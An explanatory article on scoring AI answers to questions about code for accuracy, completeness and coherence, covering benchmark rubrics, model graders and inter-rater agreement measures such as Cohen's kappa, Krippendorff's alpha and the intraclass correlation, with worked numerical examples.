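# Scoring AI answers about code for accuracy, coherence and completeness, and how reliable the scores are

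## What is graded when a model answers a question about code

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can write software and answer questions about it. A programmer might ask why a function returns an odd value, or where the login code is in a large project, and get a few paragraphs of prose in reply. To measure how good such answers are, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, most with an answer that the researchers treat as right. They mark a model's answers against a rubric, a set of written instructions on what earns or loses marks, usually for accuracy, completeness and coherence. People sometimes do the marking, but more and more often another language model does it. Researchers call this model grader an "LLM-as-a-judge".

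Researchers use the scores to compare models and the tools used with them. Developers also use scores from model graders as training feedback and as labels for new data (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

### Questions about code

A question about code calls for a prose answer on how software works, where something is in it, or why somebody wrote it that way. For the benchmark *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what developers ask by collecting 77,100 reports from the public issue trackers of 12 Python projects. A language model extracted 127,415 questions from the longer reports, of which 35.2% asked how something works, 28.4% where something is, 23.1% why and 13.3% what. Answering one of the benchmark's own questions takes code from about three files on average, and the reference answers, which the benchmark treats as correct, average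 267 words.

Most of these questions only make sense within a particular project. Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026), in *RubberDuckBench*, contrast them with typical questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, which concern a programming language in general. They took their 15 questions from comments reviewers left on proposed changes, so each is about a specific line of a specific file. The distinction is blurry in practice. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, matched 1,318 Stack Overflow questions to 134 Java projects by name, and they acknowledge that some can be answered without knowledge of the whole project.

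### Why tests and word matching fail

When a model writes a program, an evaluator can run it against tests, but an explanation of code can't be run. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoProbe*, call this an oracle problem, an oracle being whatever tells a tester what the right result is. In their notation, a model receives a repository *R* (all the files of a project) and a question *q*, and produces an answer *a*. The score is Score(*a*, *M*), where *M* is reference material such as an accepted answer or a list of facts. *R* is not an input to this function, so the grader compares the answer with other text rather than with the code. Running code can still help to establish the facts. Mohammed and colleagues wrote small test scripts to confirm the right answer to each of their questions, but they also had to write rubrics because the scripts could not grade a written answer.

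A simple way to compare a written answer with a reference answer is to count shared words. BLEU, by far the most popular such measure in research on automatic code summaries according to *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), counts how many of an answer's words, and runs of consecutive words, also occur in the reference. Word overlap can be higher for a false answer than for a correct one, as an example based on a question in *RubberDuckBench* shows. The question asks whether two ways of looking up a key in a C++ map differ, and Mohammed and colleagues accept opposite-sounding replies as equally right. If the reference is "Yes, there is a difference if the key is not in the map", the reply "No, there is no difference if the key is in the map" means much the same, and ten of its twelve words occur in the reference. The reply "Yes, there is a difference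 if the key is in the map" is false, but all twelve of its words occur in the reference.

BLEU and a model grader can also rank models differently on real answers. *CoReQA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used both to score answers to 200 questions. When the models answered without any project files, BLEU put DeepSeek-V2 above GPT-4o, 8.2 to 7.7 out of 100, while the model grader put GPT-4o ahead in every category, with 7.14 against 6.68 out of 10 for accuracy. The reversal is small, it disappeared once the models received extracts from the project, and the model grader might be wrong. But *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) gives further reason to doubt BLEU, using human scores on a related task, commenting on code changes. BLEU rose only weakly with the human scores, and the BLEU scores of good and bad comments overlapped too much to tell them apart.

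Word matching does work in some settings. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge with no connection to code, reports correlations above 0.85 between BLEU and human judgements of correctness. High correlations are easier to reach there than on explanations of code because the answers contain many names, which leave little room for paraphrase, and because the correlation compares systems by their average scores, where errors on single answers can cancel out. BLEU might suit a question whose whole answer is a file name, but it doesn't suit a 267-word explanation.

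### Accuracy, completeness and coherence

Accuracy, which many papers call correctness, is whether what an answer says about the code is true. Completeness is whether the answer covers everything the question calls for, and graders usually judge it against a reference answer or a list of points. Coherence is whether the parts of the answer fit together and follow from one another. Peng and colleagues use the word "coherence" when describing their method but label the same column "Reasoning" in their results. They distinguish it from clarity, by which they mean organisation and readability, so a readable answer can still be incoherent.

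A small example separates the three. This Python function reads a time limit from a program's settings:

```python
def load_timeout(config, default=30):
    value = config.get("timeout")
    if not value:
        return default
    return int(value)
```

The model is asked what `load_timeout` returns when the settings give `timeout` as the number 0, why, and whether the string `"0"` gives the same result. A full answer makes three points. First, the function returns 30. Second, this happens because Python counts 0 as false, so `not value` is true and the function falls back on the default. Third, the string `"0"` gives a different result because Python counts any non-empty string as true, so `not value` is false and the function returns the number 0.

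Here are three answers.

- **Partial:** "It returns 30. In Python `not 0` is true, so the function takes the `if` branch and returns the default."
- **False:** "It returns 0. The test `not value` is true only for `None`, which is what `get` returns when the key is missing. Here the key is present, so the function skips the `if` branch and returns `int(0)`. The string takes the same route and also gives 0, so the result is the same."
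- **Contradictory:** "The number 0 gives 30, because `not 0` is true and the function returns the default. The string is not empty, so it passes the test and gives 0. The function therefore uses the default only when the key is missing."

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, score accuracy and completeness from 0 to 5, taking off accuracy points for false statements and giving 5 for completeness when an answer covers every listed point. With coherence added on the same scale, reasonable scores would be:

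| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| False | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Contradictory | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The partial answer contains nothing untrue and its reasoning holds, but it ignores the string, so it makes only two of the three points. The false answer gets full marks for coherence because every step follows from its premise about `None`. That premise and the main conclusion are wrong, but the answer scores above zero for accuracy because it correctly says that `get` returns `None` for a missing key and that the string gives 0. The contradictory answer makes all three points, then draws a conclusion that contradicts its first sentence.

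Two of these scores are debatable. The false answer gets 2 for completeness because it includes only one of the three points, the result for the string. But a grader who takes completeness to mean responding to every part of the question would give it 5, raising its total from 8 to 11, above the contradictory answer's 9. The other debatable score is the contradictory answer's 3 for accuracy. An answer that contradicts itself about the code always loses some accuracy, because contradictory statements can't both be true, but the grader decides how much. An inaccurate answer can still be coherent, as the false answer shows. An answer can also be accurate but incoherent if it joins true statements with a "therefore" that doesn't hold.

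Published scores also suggest that scores in different categories can change independently. Peng and colleagues tested the model GLM-4.6 on its own and inside OpenHands, a tool that lets a model open and search a project's files. With OpenHands, completeness rose from 6.09 to 12.70 out of 20, while clarity fell from 16.53 to 13.82. The evidence is weaker for coherence, which mostly rises along with accuracy and completeness in their results. In one exception, GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher on accuracy in another tool, SWE-agent, than in OpenHands (12.94 against 12.26) but slightly lower on coherence (13.68 against 14.52). All these scores come from a model grader, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which model graders conflated qualities that their instructions treated as separate, so the coherence scores may partly reflect accuracy.

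### The choices in a grading scheme

A rubric can be general, question-specific or a mix of the two. A general rubric applies the same categories and score levels to every question. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) uses one, with a general description for each level from 1 to 10. A question-specific rubric lists points or deductions for a single question, and each separately judged point is called a rubric item. The three points about `load_timeout` would form a simple question-specific rubric. A general rubric needs no new writing when the benchmark grows, but the grader has to work out what matters in each answer. Whoever writes a question-specific rubric decides that in advance, and may get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues combine the two, using general categories and a list of key points for each question.

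A grader who has no reference answer must know the code or read it. A reference makes grading easier, but accuracy then tends to mean agreement with the reference, which may be wrong or leave out something true. Alebachew and colleagues use as their reference the answer accepted by the person who asked the question on Stack Overflow, and say they did not check its technical correctness. True statements that go beyond the reference are also hard to grade. Yang and colleagues had a model grade the same answer several times against a reference. In one run, the model treated a claim about software support as contradicting the reference and gave the answer 50%; in another, it treated the claim as a helpful elaboration and gave 90%.

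Graders can score an answer on a scale or make yes/no decisions on single items. A scale allows partial credit, but graders may disagree about what a 3 means. Yes/no items are easier to apply, but graders must count a partly made point as either made or missed. Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches, with some items that are all or nothing and others that allow, say, 4, 2 or 0 points.

Whether people or a model grader should apply the rubric depends partly on the number of answers. Mohammed and colleagues put 15 questions to 20 models three times each, and three of the researchers marked all 900 answers by hand. Peng and colleagues tried six models in five set-ups on 720 questions, and their model grader scored each of the 21,600 answers five times. They asked human engineers to mark answers from only one of the six models.

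### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another day, would give the same score. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences and link it to two kinds of error. An observed score can be written as *s* = *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the score the answer deserves, *b* is an error that recurs in the same direction and *e* is an error that varies at random. A large *e* makes scores unreliable, while a large *b* makes them invalid even if they are consistent. Peng and colleagues score an answer five times and take the most common result, which reduces *e* but does not change *b*.

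If ten graders all read completeness as "responds to every part of the question", all ten will give the false answer about `load_timeout` a 5. They agree perfectly, but if the benchmark's builders wanted to know how many of the right points an answer makes, all ten scores are wrong. *LLJ Cards* (2026) counts a model grader's scores as valid when one can interpret them meaningfully in terms of the concept being assessed, and researchers have to define that concept before anyone can check whether the scores are valid.

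A model grader can give the same answer the same score twice for different reasons, which makes it hard to say what the score measures. Yang and colleagues describe an answer that got 80% in two runs of the same grader. In one run, the grader faulted it for lacking a specific example from the reference, and in the other for being longer and more complicated than the reference.

Different graders can make the same systematic error, as happened in a study that was not about code. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) concerns a system in which several language models work together. The researchers wanted to count false assertions, but their grader counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including those in which one model was only reporting another's mistake. Three capable model graders reproduced the error when the researchers scored their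 labels in the same way. A better grader would not have helped, because the grader was asked the wrong question.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their grader with people or with other model graders, but argue that for ranking models, a consistent grader matters more than a correctly calibrated one. This common defence of unchecked model graders holds if the grader's error is the same for every model, because a constant *b* cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In the teammate case, the error varied with the difference between set-ups that the study was meant to measure, so it biased the comparison. The same would happen with answers about code if a grader favoured long answers and one of the models wrote longer ones.

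## How agreement between graders is calculated

Researchers check whether scores are reliable by having two or more graders score the same answers and calculating how closely the scores match, which is called inter-rater agreement. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) adds that the graders must work separately and from the same instructions, and that the answers should be a random sample of the kind the rubric is for. The same formulas measure self-consistency when applied to one grader's repeated scores of the same answers.

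There are dozens of formulas for calculating agreement between graders. Hayes and Krippendorff cite a 1988 comparison of 43 for unordered categories alone. The formulas measure different things, so the same scores can show excellent agreement by one formula and poor agreement by another.

### Pass/fail verdicts

Percentage agreement is the number of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, divided by the total number of answers. Some of those matches may be luck. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, give an example in which two people each say yes to 90 of 100 items and agree on 82, with 81 joint yeses and one joint no. This agreement is no evidence that either person looked at the items, because two people who said yes to 90% of items at random would also agree on about 82. They would both say yes to about 81 items (0.9 × 0.9 =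 0.81) and both say no to about one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa therefore measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is negative if the graders agree less often than expected by chance.

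Suppose two graders mark 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. Kappa depends on which verdicts they agree on:

| | Balanced verdicts | Mostly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the answer | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both graders fail it | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
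| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced case each grader passes half the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the other case each grader passes 90 answers, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) analyse this second table and 13 others in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

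Kappa is lower when one verdict is very common because two graders can then agree most of the time just by giving that verdict. The better test is whether they fail the same answers. In the second table, each grader failed ten answers, but only five were the same. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe a proposal to report agreement on each verdict separately. For the second table, this gives 2 × 85 / (90 + 90) = 0.94 for passes and 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.50 for fails. In the balanced table, both are 0.90.

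The effect can be large with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 matches were on the same one of the two verdicts. In the paper's analysis, splitting the matches 27 to 26 with everything else unchanged raised kappa to 0.77.

One response is to use the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which is 2*p*ₒ − 1. It gives 0.80 for both of the tables above. But it would also give 0.80 if a model grader passed all 100 answers and a person passed 90 of them, because the two would agree 90% of the time. The model grader can't detect a bad answer in this case, and Cohen's kappa is 0.

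Kappa can be higher when graders have different pass rates than when they have the same one, even if they agree on just as many items. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the graders agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.17 when each grader says yes to 60 items, but 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to 30. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa partly for this reason.

There is also evidence that kappa's correction for chance is wrong in practice. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers could measure the true reliability of people's judgements. Percentage agreement predicted it much better than kappa and two similar measures did (a squared correlation of 0.841 against 0.312). The chance agreement these measures assumed was negatively correlated with the actual chance agreement, perhaps because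 people who read the material rarely guess. This is a good reason not to treat 0.44 as the "real" agreement behind the 90%. But percentage agreement is still misleading for the grader that passes everything, so it is safest to publish all four counts.

### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a 15 against a 16 as just as bad a disagreement as a 2 against a 19. Quadratic-weighted kappa takes the size of the difference into account:

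κ_w = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the first grader scored *i* and the second scored *j*. The share expected by chance, *e*ᵢⱼ, is the share the first grader scored *i* multiplied by the share the second scored *j*. So weighted kappa compares the squared differences between the graders with those we would get by pairing their scores at random. Because of the squaring, one 4-point difference counts as much as sixteen 1-point differences. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted measures suit many tasks better but find their values even harder to interpret. A weighted kappa of 0.8, for example, could come from many small differences or a few large ones.

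Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way but handles any number of graders and allows for missing scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

If every grader has scored every answer, *D*ₒ is the average disagreement over all pairs of scores for the same answer. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement over all pairs of scores in a single pool, regardless of who gave them or to which answer. Alpha measures how much less scores for the same answer disagree than scores drawn from the pool. For the two pass/fail tables, alpha is 0.80 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

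The disagreement between two scores can be their squared difference, or it can be 0 for a match and 1 for anything else. There is also a version for ranks. The choice makes a big difference. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated newspaper articles on a four-level scale, from a candidate being a sure loser to a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when they treated the levels as ordered and 0.48 when they treated them as unordered, since most disagreements were only one level apart. A paper that reports alpha needs to say which version it used. (Cronbach's alpha is a different measure, and it ignores differences in how high the graders score overall.)

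### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two graders' scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For scores *x* and *y*, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

Spearman correlation applies the Pearson correlation formula to the ranks of the scores, so it measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers. Either correlation can be high even if the graders never give an answer the same score.

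The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write the score that grader *j* gives answer *i* as

*x*ᵢⱼ = μ + *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *v*ᵢⱼ

In this equation μ is the average score and *r*ᵢ is how far above or below average the answer deserves to be. The grader's severity, *c*ⱼ, is a tendency to mark higher or lower than others across the board, and *v*ᵢⱼ is random error. If *R*, *C* and *V* are the variances of these last three terms, then

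consistency ICC = *R* / (*R* + *V*)

absolute-agreement ICC = *R* / (*R* + *C* + *V*)

The consistency form measures whether graders see the same gaps between answers, and the absolute-agreement form measures whether they give the same scores. To estimate the variances from *n* answers and *k* graders, researchers calculate three mean squares. MSR is *k* times the variance of the answers' average scores. MSC is *n* times the variance of the graders' average scores. MSE is the variation left over after allowing for both sets of averages. The estimates are then (MSR − MSE) / *k* for *R*, (MSC − MSE) / *n* for *C* and MSE for *V*.

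When the consistency ICC is well above the absolute-agreement ICC, it is a sign that the graders differ in severity, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both. Neither ICC can detect an error that all the graders share, because adding the same constant to every grader's scores leaves both unchanged.

An ICC can also describe either a single grader's scores or the average of several graders' scores, and averages are more reliable. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers rated medical guidelines. The ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of the four. A reader who saw only the 0.91 might think one reviewer is enough. Researchers need similar care when they compare a model grader with the pooled scores of several people.

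### A grader who is always 4 points lower

Suppose two graders score five answers, each out of 20 points. The first gives 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10. The second scores each answer 4 points lower, giving 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6.

| Measure | What it tells us | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How often the scores are identical | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better than chance that is | −0.14 |
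| Quadratic-weighted kappa | How small the differences are, compared with random pairing of the two graders' scores | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | How small the differences are, compared with pairs from one pool of scores | 0.40 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Whether the graders give the same scores | 0.56 |
| ICC, consistency | Whether the graders see the same gaps between answers | 1.00 |
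| Pearson correlation | Whether the scores follow a straight line | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | Whether the order is the same | 1.00 |

The last three are perfect even though the graders never give the same score. For the ICC, the variance between answers is 10, the variance in the graders' severity is 8, and there is no random error, so consistency is 10 / 10 and absolute agreement is 10 / 18.

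Weighted kappa and alpha both divide the average squared difference, 16, by a baseline, but they calculate the baseline differently. Weighted kappa uses the average squared difference when the first grader's scores are paired at random with the second's. This is 32, so weighted kappa is 1 − 16/32 = 0.50. Alpha also includes pairs of scores from the same grader, which don't have the 4-point gap between the graders. This lowers its baseline to 26.7, so alpha is 1 − 16/26.7 = 0.40.

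If the pass mark is 12, the first grader passes four answers and the second passes only two, but they rank the five answers identically. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* similarly notes that consistency between raters is enough for picking out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. On a benchmark, a constant difference in severity between graders doesn't affect the comparison if one grader marks every model. If the first grader marks one model and the second grader marks another, the second model has a 4-point disadvantage.

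A difference between graders can also lower the consistency ICC without changing the Pearson correlation. If the second grader halves every score, giving 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, the correlation is still 1, but the consistency ICC drops to 0.80 because the gaps between the scores have shrunk.

All of these measures except percentage agreement depend on how much the answers vary in quality. If the first grader's scores were 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, and the second grader's were still 4 points lower, the absolute-agreement ICC would rise from 0.56 to 0.83, although the graders would be no closer than before. When nearly all the answers are equally good, graders can be within a point of each other every time and still get a low ICC. It therefore helps to report the average difference in points as well, especially when comparing graders across benchmarks.

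### How high is high enough

The best-known thresholds for alpha are 0.8 for reliable data and 0.667 for tentative conclusions. They come from content analysis, in which people sort texts such as news stories into categories. In 1980 Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta urged computational linguists to adopt kappa, and they adopted similar thresholds along with it. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, for example, cites Carletta for the rule that a kappa above 0.8 is good and one from 0.68 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions.

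On another popular scale for kappa, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. For the ICC, *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fracture scans, uses bands from Cicchetti in which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. So 0.65 is "substantial" as a kappa and "good" as an ICC, but as an alpha it is too low even for tentative conclusions.

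Recent papers still use these thresholds. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) applies the 0.667 threshold to marks for student programs. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) uses the Landis and Koch bands to judge a language model's labels for child welfare records, and reports PABAK alongside kappa.

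Thresholds for acceptable agreement are only conventions. Lombard and colleagues found no established standard, and *Better Than Their Reputation?* (2012) quotes Krippendorff as saying that "except for perfect agreement, there are no magical numbers". Liljequist and colleagues say the acceptable level should depend on what the scores are for. Krippendorff's reason for choosing 0.8 concerned finding correlations between variables, whereas benchmark builders usually want to compare models' average scores. Random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of answers, so an alpha of 0.6 might be good enough for that comparison. If the remaining disagreement systematically favours one model, though, even an alpha of 0.85 might not be good enough.

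### One figure for several categories

Krippendorff notes that alpha measures reliability "one variable at a time", so a rubric with three categories needs three alphas. Averaging them can hide low agreement in one category. If alpha is 0.90 for accuracy, 0.85 for completeness and 0.35 for coherence, the average is 0.70, which is above the threshold for tentative conclusions even though the alpha for coherence is far below it. Lombard and colleagues call the use of a single figure across variables "a very poor practice", but they cite a review of 128 articles on consumer behaviour in which 36% gave only an overall figure.

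Putting all the scores into one calculation can be even more misleading than averaging. Here two graders score four answers out of 20 for completeness and clarity:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, first grader | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Completeness, second grader | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Clarity, first grader | 14 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Clarity, second grader | 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

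Within each category, the correlation between the graders is exactly 0, so they don't agree at all about which answers are better. But if we combine all eight pairs of scores, the correlation is 0.96, because both graders give much higher scores for clarity than for completeness. A gap this large between categories is realistic, since GLM-4.6's *SWE-QA* scores without extra tools were about as far apart.

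Messer and colleagues calculate alpha separately for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation. Artstein warns in a chapter on agreement studies that even a separate figure for each category can hide variation between questions or between graders.

### Sample size and confidence intervals

An agreement figure from a sample of answers is only an estimate. For the two pass/fail tables, the usual large-sample formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80, and about 0.16 to 0.73 for the kappa of 0.44. Both tables have 100 answers, but the second interval is much wider because kappa in that table depends heavily on a small number of fails. Suppose both graders had failed two of the ten answers they disagreed on, one that only the first grader had failed and one that only the second had failed. Kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.59. The same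 change in the balanced table would raise it only from 0.80 to 0.84. Four times as many answers would make each interval about half as wide.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping to get a confidence interval for alpha. A computer draws pairs of scores at random from the data, with repeats allowed, until it has as many pairs as the original data. It then recalculates alpha, and does both steps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In their newspaper example, alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The ratings almost certainly met a threshold of 0.70, since the estimated probability that the true alpha was lower was about 1%, but they probably didn't meet a threshold of 0.80, for which that probability was about 95%.

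The number of answers can overstate how much evidence there is. In *RubberDuckBench*, for example, each of the 15 questions has 60 graded answers, and two graders who disagree about what a question calls for may disagree on many of its answers for the same reason. A bootstrap that resamples individual answers treats them as independent, so its interval will tend to be too narrow. Resampling whole questions, with all their answers, is safer, but 15 questions is still a small sample.

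## How benchmarks word their categories and add up the marks

Five published grading schemes for questions about code are detailed enough to compare. Peng and colleagues designed one for SWE-QA, and *SWE-QA-Pro* adapts it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a shorter one for Code-QA-Bench, and Alebachew and colleagues wrote one for StackRepoQA, their set of Stack Overflow questions. *DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the SWE-QA questions to test a new tool for exploring code, with three model graders instead of SWE-QA's one.

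| Scheme | Categories | Marks for each | Model graders | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-QA | Accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity, coherence | 1–20 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Majority vote over five runs |
| SWE-QA-Pro | The same five | 1–10 | GPT-5 | Mean of three runs |
| Code-QA-Bench | Accuracy, completeness, specificity | 0–5 | GPT-5.4 | One grader's scores |
| StackRepoQA | Accuracy, completeness, faithfulness, conciseness | 1–10 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Mean of both graders |
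| DeepRepoQA | The same five as SWE-QA | 0–20 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mean of the three graders |

Only accuracy and completeness appear in all five schemes. Relevance means keeping to the question, and specificity means naming particular files and functions. Some categories conflict. A longer answer can gain marks for completeness by covering more points, but it may lose marks for conciseness. Alebachew and colleagues publish only an average over their four categories, so two models with the same score could have opposite strengths.

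### The wording of the score levels

SWE-QA's 20-point scale has six descriptions, the same number as SWE-QA-Pro's 10-point scale. In SWE-QA they cover 20, 16–19, 12–15, 8–11, 4–7 and 1–3. The wording doesn't distinguish a 12 from a 15, so the grader has to choose a score within the band without guidance. An answer that fits the 12–15 description in all five categories could get a total anywhere from 60 to 75.

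Peng and colleagues also tell the grader to be strict. High scores should be rare, average answers should get between 8 and 15, and a grader unsure between two bands should choose the lower one. *SWE-QA-Pro* tells the grader to treat 5 out of 10 as average and to keep scores above 7 for clearly strong answers. Scores depend on these instructions as well as on the answers, so 60% doesn't mean that 60% of what a model wrote was true. The highest average accuracy score is 12.94 out of 20 in SWE-QA and 4.80 out of 5 in Code-QA-Bench, which doesn't tell the grader to be strict. The questions and models also differ, so the wording may not be the main cause, but scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

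Code-QA-Bench's prompt has no score levels. Zhang and colleagues give their rules for scoring accuracy and completeness in the body of their paper, but the full prompt in the appendix omits them and has one short question per category, such as "Are the factual claims correct?" The list of key points gives some guidance on completeness, since an answer that makes half of them should get about half marks. There is no similar guide for accuracy, so if one of ten statements is false, one grader might give a 4 and another a 2, depending on how much the false statement matters to them.

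Some wording makes two categories count the same fault. In both SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro, the description of a partially correct answer includes "errors or omissions". The partial answer about `load_timeout` contains nothing false, but under this wording it could lose marks for accuracy as well as completeness because it leaves out the string. In Code-QA-Bench it should lose marks only for completeness. In SWE-QA, each of the four ways of giving models access to code raised both accuracy and completeness scores for all six models. The overlap may partly explain why the two scores rose together, but seeing the code should also make answers more accurate and complete, so the pattern doesn't show how much the overlap matters.

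### What counts as coherence

SWE-QA's top score for coherence (labelled "reasoning" in its tables) requires clear, logical and well-structured reasoning that "matches reference quality". Answers with noticeable logical jumps or organisation problems get 12–15, and those with no clear reasoning get 1–3.

This wording makes it hard to tell coherence from clarity. Peng and colleagues define clarity as organisation and readability, but in the prompt the clarity levels describe fluent and unambiguous language, and the coherence levels cover organisation. An answer with sound reasoning but awkwardly ordered paragraphs would therefore lose marks for coherence.

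The wording also doesn't settle how to score some common cases. None of the levels mentions contradictions. The contradictory answer about `load_timeout` might get 12–15 if the grader treats its last sentence as a logical jump, or 1–3 if the grader finds the logic chaotic. The false answer is also hard to score. Each step follows from the last, which suggests 16–19, but a grader who compares it with the reference point by point may judge the argument bad because its premise is false. A quarter of SWE-QA's questions ask where something is, and a correct answer may just name a file and a function, with no reasoning to mark.

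In the DeepRepoQA study, Peng and colleagues instead define the category as the "logical soundness, depth, and validity" of the reasoning behind an answer. In logic, a sound argument must have true premises, so the false answer would fail. Depth includes how much detail the answer gives, which overlaps with completeness.

The SWE-QA grader separates coherence from clarity to some extent. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model answered without seeing the project, it averaged 15.75 for clarity but only 8.15 for coherence, close to its 7.41 for accuracy. A model that can't see the code often has to guess, and a wrong guess can still be coherent. The low coherence score could mean that the guesses were badly argued, or that the grader marked down the reasoning because the conclusions were wrong. To find out, researchers would need to grade answers that are wrong but well argued, like the false answer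 about `load_timeout`.

One result in the DeepRepoQA study suggests that accuracy and coherence scores are somewhat independent. When the researchers removed the part of their tool that rates each step of a search, accuracy fell by 2.42 points while coherence rose by 0.13. The scores would not have moved in opposite directions if graders had simply reused their accuracy judgement for coherence, but this was a single comparison with one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

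### Repeated scores and multiple graders

Peng and colleagues take a majority vote of five scores in each category. This would work well for pass/fail verdicts, where five votes always produce a majority, but five votes might not produce one when there are 20 possible scores. For example, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 have no most common value, and 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14 have two most common values. The researchers give no rule for either case and don't report how often each came up.

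Even when one score is the most common, it may be a poor summary. If the five scores are 8, 8, 13, 14 and 15, a vote picks 8, although the median is 13 and the mean is 11.6. This happens because a vote ignores how close 13, 14 and 15 are to each other. *SWE-QA-Pro* avoids this by using the mean.

The vote may have made little difference, because Peng and colleagues say they set the temperature of all their models, which controls how much the output varies at random, to 0. If this included the grader, its five scores would usually have been the same or nearly so. As another precaution, they shuffled the order of the answers, but this probably had little effect because the prompt contains only one answer.

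Using different graders can change the results much more. The SWE-QA and DeepRepoQA papers both report scores for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 on the same 720 questions:

| | SWE-QA's grader | DeepRepoQA's three graders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no repository | 61.41 | 51.99 |
| Kimi K2, no repository | 51.47 | 50.45 |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenHands | 70.79 | 64.22 |
| Kimi K2 in OpenHands | 66.18 | 65.30 |

Without the repository, GPT-5.1 is almost 10 points ahead of Kimi K2 in one paper and less than 2 points ahead in the other. In OpenHands, Kimi K2 is ahead. Without the repository, GPT-5.1 loses the most points on coherence, falling from 11.33 to 7.15, which fits with how loosely the papers define it.

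The two papers may have graded the same answers, since they report identical average lengths for the models' inputs and outputs in all four of these cases. But they give different limits on a model's steps in OpenHands, 10 and 15, so the later paper may have reused the length figures for new answers. If the answers were the same, the choice of graders and prompt was enough to change which model came first.

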